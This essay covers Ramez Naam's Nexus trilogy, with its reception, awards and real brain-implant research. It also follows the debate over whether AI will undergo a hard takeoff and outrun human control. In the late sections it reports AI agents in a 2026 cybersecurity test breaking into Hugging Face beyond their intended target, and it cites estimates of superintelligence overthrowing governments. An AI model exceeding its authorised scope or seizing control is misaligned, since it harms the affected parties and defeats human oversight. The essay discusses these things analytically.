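Roberts's broader objection to the plot was that Naam could replace Nexus with heroin, a nuclear weapon or a computer virus without changing the basic story. Cult leaders have always controlled their followers without nanotechnology, so Sam's childhood could have taken place in 1970. The objection applies to the fights and chases, which take up a lot of *Nexus*, but it applies less well to the scenes that set them off. Heroin would not have exposed Sam as a spy the moment she took it with Kade's friends. The objection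 fails for *Crux*, where the plot depends on the back door in Nexus 5.

Other critics thought the action got in the way of the ideas. David's Book World's *Clarke Award 2014* (2014) put *Nexus* in joint last place among the six novels shortlisted for that year's Arthur C. Clarke Award, because a "humdrum thriller plot" overwhelmed its reflections on the drug. SF Encyclopedia's *Naam, Ramez* acknowledges that the story slides into technothriller routines at points, but finds that Naam rescues it by constantly adding speculative ideas.

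Few reviewers defended Naam's prose. The blogger Jake Seliger looked for an evocative sentence to quote and found none. In *Briefly noted*, he gave examples of what he found instead, such as a character's prediction that Nexus 5 will "spread like wildfire", and "Sam took her time in replying", where "paused" would do. He considered each fault minor but thought they added up. Roberts thought Naam overused "slammed", "spasmed" and "smashed", and could not follow who was hitting whom. Near the end, Naam reduces a fight to notes such as "Spin, dodge, strike", which Roberts almost preferred. Both critics quoted enough to make their complaints convincing. Seliger recommended reading *Nexus* for its plot instead. He also thought it raised the question of what makes someone an individual if another person can plant memories and preferences in their mind.

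### Awards and film rights

Roberts questioned the jury's judgment in his review of the Clarke Award shortlist. The award goes to the best science-fiction novel published in Britain, and that year's jury chose six finalists from 121 submissions. Sales had skipped *Nexus* after seeing negative reviews (*Thoughts on the 2014 Clarke Award shortlist*, 2014). The trilogy did better in the United States, where it won three prizes.

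| Year | Honour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | NPR's best books of the year | *Nexus* listed |
| 2014 | Arthur C. Clarke Award | *Nexus* shortlisted |
| 2014 | Kitschies Golden Tentacle, for debut novels | *Nexus* shortlisted |
| 2014 | John W. Campbell Award for Best New Writer | Naam a finalist |
| 2014 | Prometheus Award | *Nexus* won jointly with Doctorow's *Homeland*; *Crux* a finalist |
| 2014 | Endeavour Award | *Nexus* tied with Ken Scholes's *Requiem* |
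| 2016 | Philip K. Dick Award | *Apex* won |
| 2016 | Prometheus Award | *Apex* a finalist |

Members of the Libertarian Futurist Society vote for the Prometheus Award, which goes to fiction about liberty. In *Ramez Naam's Acceptance Speech* (2014), Naam guessed that more than half of the past winners were Marxists or socialists, and praised the society's honesty in choosing them. The Endeavour Award is for writers from the Pacific Northwest, and Locus' *2014 Endeavour Award Winners* (2014) lists the novelist Catherine Asaro among the three judges. The Philip K. Dick Award is for books first published in the United States as paperbacks. The ceremony for Naam's win took place on 25 March 2016, the date given in Locus' *2016 Philip K. Dick Award Nominees* (2016), though some lists date the win to 2015, the year *Apex* came out.

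Paramount bought the film rights to *Nexus* in March 2013. According to io9's *Ramez Naam's nanotech mind-control novel Nexus gets a movie deal*, the producers included the director Darren Aronofsky, and his frequent collaborator Ari Handel was negotiating to write the script with Mark Heyman. The project seems to have stalled after that. Movie Insider lists the film as "announced", with no director or cast, and the only status update is Paramount's purchase of the rights. After the first season of *Westworld* ended in December 2016, Naam told Recursor.tv that he had a television project he could not say much about, but he did not connect it to *Nexus*.

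### Naam's audience among technologists

In *Ramez Naam on Nexus*, Naam (2013) discussed the first book for 54 minutes at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, on 14 January 2013, less than four weeks after the ebook came out. The description of the talk opens with a political question, "Who decides what you can put in your brain?", and then turns to how people should choose between liberty and security. The novel's setting was familiar to an audience of software engineers because its heroes write code, argue about releasing it and hide a flaw in it.

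Two years later, Naam addressed the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that promotes long-term thinking. His talk, *Enhancing Humans, Advancing Humanity* (Naam, 2015), was mostly about genes. He argued that preventing some inherited diseases will be far easier than raising intelligence, because prevention takes a change to one gene, while raising intelligence would mean adjusting hundreds.

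Naam's closest contact with people who work on brain technology came in March 2017, when he gave the keynote at the XTech conference on the science that had inspired the novels and what it might mean for society. In *Our Future Cyborg Brains*, Naam (2017) thanks Zack Lynch, who founded a trade association for the neurotechnology industry, and the neuroscientist Adam Gazzaley for inviting him. The invitation shows that people in the field knew his work and wanted to hear about it, but it is much weaker evidence of influence than a researcher or company founder crediting the trilogy for a decision about what to build.

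## Naam's forecasts and what had happened by 2026

Outside the novels, Naam expected people to communicate through brain implants, and he did not expect a mind like Shu's for a long time. He has been partly right about the implants. One of his main arguments about artificial minds has failed, and researchers still disagree about another.

### Brain implants

On the day *Nexus* came out, Naam published *Re-Wiring the Brain*, an essay on the real experiments behind the drug. More than 200,000 people already had cochlear implants, which send sound into the auditory nerve. A typical implant has only 22 electrodes to stimulate about 30,000 nerve fibers, yet it lets a deaf person hold a conversation. Jens Naumann, who had lost both eyes, regained some sight in 2002 when William Dobelle connected a camera on Naumann's glasses to his visual cortex. The image was a grid of 16 by 16 pixels.

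Other researchers had read signals from the brain. After a stroke left Johnny Ray unable to move or speak, the neuroscientist Phillip Kennedy and a surgeon put a single electrode in his motor cortex, and over several months Ray learned to type with a cursor. Animal experiments went further. At Wake Forest University, an implant recorded monkeys' brain activity while they learned a task. The researchers then gave the monkeys cocaine, which made them worse at the task, but switching on the implant raised their scores above their normal level.

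To get from these experiments to Nexus, Naam relied on the rule of thumb that roughly the same neurons fire when a person sees, remembers or imagines a red triangle. He therefore expected implants to send out imagined pictures, which a second implant could deliver to someone else. This is the weakest step in his reasoning, because the overlap is only rough and no two brains have the same wiring, so a pattern copied from one person's neurons would not mean the same thing in another's. The drug in the novels gets around this by mapping each user's brain first.

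When Naam spoke at the Long Now Foundation in July 2015, he could also cite experiments that linked brains directly. Researchers had joined the brains of rats so that one rat knew what another had learned, and others had linked people's brains at a distance. In a well-known demonstration at the University of Washington, one man imagined moving his hand, which triggered a magnetic pulse to a second man's brain and made the second man's finger press a key.

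Reading signals out of the brain has since improved a great deal. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card and colleagues, 2024) describes implanting 256 electrodes in a man whose speech had become almost unintelligible because of the nerve disease ALS. When he tries to talk, software turns the activity of his motor cortex into speech sounds and then into words. Over more than eight months it got 97.5% of the words right, from a vocabulary of 125,000. The team reported in 2025 that he had used the system at home for nearly two years, averaging 56 words a minute, and had kept a full-time job.

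Sending signals into the brain has gone less well. Naam thought in 2012 that tens or even hundreds of thousands of blind people might have retinal implants within a decade. Strickland and Harris (2022) found in *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* that Second Sight, the best-known maker, had abandoned the technology when it had only a few hundred users.

Naam also recognised that few people would have brain surgery without a very good reason. He liked a proposal by the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás to thread carbon nanotubes into the brain through the bloodstream. Subsense, a Californian company that announced itself publicly in 2025, plans something closer to Nexus: delivering nanoparticles through the nose and exchanging signals with them from a headset. In 2025 this was a research programme rather than a product.

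Most of what makes Nexus frightening is still fiction. The man in Card's study has about one electrode for every 340 million neurons in a human brain, while the drug coats the neurons themselves. Nobody can pass a memory or a mood to another person, or run a program that talks or fights through someone else's body. The closest real equivalent to Kade's "Bruce Lee" software makes a finger twitch.

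### The case against a near Singularity

In February 2014 Naam wrote two guest posts for the novelist Charles Stross's blog. He didn't believe a Singularity was coming, at least in the near future. *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) reproduces the opening, where he wrote that people "naturally assume" he believes in it because he writes about uploaded brains and teaches at a place called Singularity University.

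The word comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In 1993 he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That intelligence would then build a better one, which would do the same, with each round taking less time than the last. Naam called this scenario, known as a hard takeoff, "almost certainly wrong".

Naam also doubted that anyone would soon build a sentient AI. He argued that nobody knew how, and that companies had no reason to try, because nobody wants a self-driving car that might refuse to enter certain neighbourhoods or ask for a raise. Customers would like an AI secretary that took complex instructions, but it could be "all artifice" and wouldn't need an inner life. He expected the ethical problems of owning a sentient being to slow research too.

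Naam also argued that superhuman minds already exist, Intel among them, and have not set off an intelligence explosion. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. This loop has helped computing power double at regular intervals, but the intervals have not shrunk. A commenter on *Are we headed for a Singularity?* objected that steady doubling is exponential growth, so Intel was a poor example of a mind that fails to grow. Another weakness of the comparison is that software can copy itself, while Intel cannot copy its best engineer overnight.

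### The takeoff model

Naam argued against a hard takeoff on the grounds that the difficulty of designing an intelligence probably rises faster than the intelligence itself. Suppose a team with a combined intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2. If difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, the job took 4 units of work. The AI is twice as capable as the team, so it can do 8 units, which is enough to build an AI of √8, or 2.83. That AI can do 11.3 units and build one of 3.36. The gains shrink from 41% to 19% and then to 9%, and the series never passes 4, which is twice the first AI's intelligence.

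In the original post, as quoted in Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam wrote that the first AI could only design a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. That would follow if the team had been able to build only an AI of intelligence 1, but Naam had just assumed that it built one of intelligence 2. As Gwern points out, an AI could in any case match its own intelligence by copying itself. Naam corrected the figure in the version on his own website.

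The result depends on how steeply difficulty rises with intelligence. If difficulty grows as intelligence to the power *k*, an AI of intelligence *I* can build one of intelligence 2 × *I*^(1/*k*). For any *k* above 1, the series levels off at 2^(1/(*k*−1)) times the first AI's intelligence.

| *k* | Gain of the second AI over the first | Limit, as a multiple of the first AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | none; intelligence doubles every time |
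| 1.1 | 88% | 1,024 |
| 1.5 | 59% | 4 |
| 2 | 41% | 2 |
| 3 | 26% | 1.4 |

Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless difficulty is linear or very close to it. That is true if a takeoff means endless growth. But at *k* = 1.1 the series still rises about a thousandfold, although it takes 25 generations to pass half of that. Naam had no measurement of *k*, only examples of problems that scale badly.

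The unit in this model is the intelligence of the whole team, and Naam thought that building the first smarter-than-human AI would take tens of thousands of people. Even with *k* = 2, an AI that stopped at the limit of 4 would therefore be four times as intelligent as all of them together. Gwern argues that Vinge never needed the growth to be infinite, only to stop above the human level. Small advantages can also be decisive. By Gwern's calculation, the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and won about 99.8% of five-game matches.

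The model also holds the AI's resources fixed. Naam acknowledged that the curves left out improvements in hardware over time. If an AI's output is its intelligence multiplied by its computing power, then for *k* = 2 the ceiling rises in proportion to computing power, so a hundredfold increase would raise it from 4 to 400. Gwern considers the fixed resources the model's glaring flaw, because an AI that needs more computation for its next improvement can acquire it.

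The model also leaves out time, since it counts generations rather than months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the time each loop takes as pivotal. Growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if that time rapidly approaches zero, which supports Naam against the most extreme version of Vinge's story. The paper also identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, and this could still be fast enough to worry about.

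### Two replies

William Hertling, another science-fiction novelist, answered Naam that February. He agreed that there would be no hard takeoff and added that an AI would need a long time to test improvements to itself. In his example, the first AI needs 10,000 computers, which makes it too big to run many tests side by side. If it tests 1,000 ideas, and each takes 10 hours of training and 2 hours of testing, one round lasts 1.4 years.

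But he thought a soft takeoff would be enough to put the future out of human control. At the usual rate of progress, an AI that needs 10,000 computers at first will need 100 a decade later and one a decade after that. In twenty years, one AI could become a civilisation of AIs, none smarter than the first, or it could run 10,000 times faster. Hertling compared this to chess, where the best program can run on millions of machines while strong human players number in the hundreds or thousands.

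He also rejected the claim about incentives, because investors were already putting billions of dollars into the field and even a customer-service agent needs goals and some initiative in pursuing them. His last objection was political: people are less likely to prepare for the Singularity if they hear that it is far off.

The journalist George Dvorsky made a different argument in a debate with Naam, *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* He said that a dangerous AI need not be sentient or reason like a human, and that nobody was claiming its intelligence would become infinite. In his view, many narrow systems, each better than people at its own job and acting too fast for anyone to follow, could do catastrophic damage. He cited the computer worm Stuxnet as an example of what such systems might do, and doubted that firewalls would stop them.

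Naam granted much of this. He agreed that countries would probably race to build autonomous weapons, because a remote pilot is slow and an enemy can jam the signal. He answered that people should aim for resilience. Cheap gene sequencing might help a terrorist design a virus, but it also lets a doctor in the field identify one quickly, and a local printer might one day produce the vaccine. In the debate with Dvorsky, he extended the argument to AI, saying that a technology that creates a risk can also protect against that risk if enough people have the technology.

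### Incentives and ability

The incentive argument has failed. Naam wrote in 2014 that "very little strong AI work is happening". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the AI company Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Recursive self-improvement, the loop in Naam's model, means AI building better AI. According to a post reproduced with one of Naam's recent essays, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that his company ranks recursive self-improvement above making models that sell.

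Naam could reply that he was talking about sentience. Companies did build the secretary he described, and they did not set out to give it feelings. But he used the lack of demand for sentient machines to explain why general-purpose machines were far away, and general-purpose machines turned out to be what companies wanted most. Hertling and Dvorsky had both seen that a machine could have general abilities without being sentient. Naam's point about not knowing how to build a mind had the same weakness, because developers got general abilities by training very large networks, without a theory of how minds work. Unsettled questions about the moral status of these systems have not stopped companies from racing to build them.

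Protein folding, one of Naam's favourite examples of a real problem that defeats brute computing power, has also held up badly as an example. Gwern answers by pointing to AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that learned to predict protein structures accurately without solving the underlying equations.

### The dispute over takeoff

Naam returned to the subject in 2026 after years of writing mostly about clean energy. He now calls himself an AI optimist. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, published in April, he sees "no wall in sight" for AI models but thinks superintelligence will require new algorithms, not just more computing power.

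His fullest statement is *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and asks how strong this feedback loop is. He estimates from the best current data that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still argues from diminishing returns, but he now tries to measure what he assumed in 2014. Ideas get harder to find and each step takes far more resources, so better AI may be needed just to keep up the present pace. He adds that he "could be wrong", since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

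He disputed the argument from copies the next month in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), which doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains. *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that adding agents and computing power brings more repetition and waste, so progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

New evidence arrived in November from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which had studied Anthropic at the company's request. Salvaggio reports that METR estimated Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. If METR is right, the heading "We’re Not Seeing Signs of Acceleration"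 in Naam's September essay is no longer true. Still, a single doubling of speed is not a runaway, which would require each speed-up to produce another.

Informed people still disagree widely about how soon that could happen. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel, a podcaster, had thought this much further off earlier in the year. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, a veteran safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Noah Smith, who published Naam's September essay on his blog Noahpinion, is agnostic about a takeoff but expects the AI of 2040, when *Nexus* begins, to look "godlike"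 either way.

### One mind or many

At the Long Now Foundation in 2015, the host asked Naam whether superintelligent AI threatened humanity's existence. According to the foundation's summary of the talk, Naam said no, because "software almost never does anything well by accident" and nothing really capable is developed in isolation. The villain of *Apex*, published two months earlier, is an isolated and extremely capable mind. This contradicts his answer less than it seems to. Shu's abilities didn't arise by accident, because she began as a brilliant scientist, and her captors isolated her only after a well-funded project had created her.

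The remark about accidents has not held up as well. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing their hacking skill, so the skill was no surprise, but nobody intended them to target Hugging Face. Software can therefore do unintended harm very competently, using skills its developers expected it to have.

Naam's remark about isolation has become central to his thinking. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)* he writes that science fiction often has a single super-powerful AI because it suits the plot, and his own last novel fits that description. He sees a different reality, in which the title of most capable model changed hands 14 times in twelve months among four companies, and models that anyone can download were perhaps three months behind. Naam (2026), in *Two AI Futures to Choose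 From*, prefers this "messy" world to one that trusts a single perfect AI and whoever builds it first. By November, in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he was calling concentration of power the greatest risk.

Naam made this same resilience argument to Dvorsky, and it depends on whether he is right about takeoff. When progress is steady, a rival three months behind can still defend itself against the leader. But if Patel is right that automated research will compress many years of progress into one, three months could be a very long lead.
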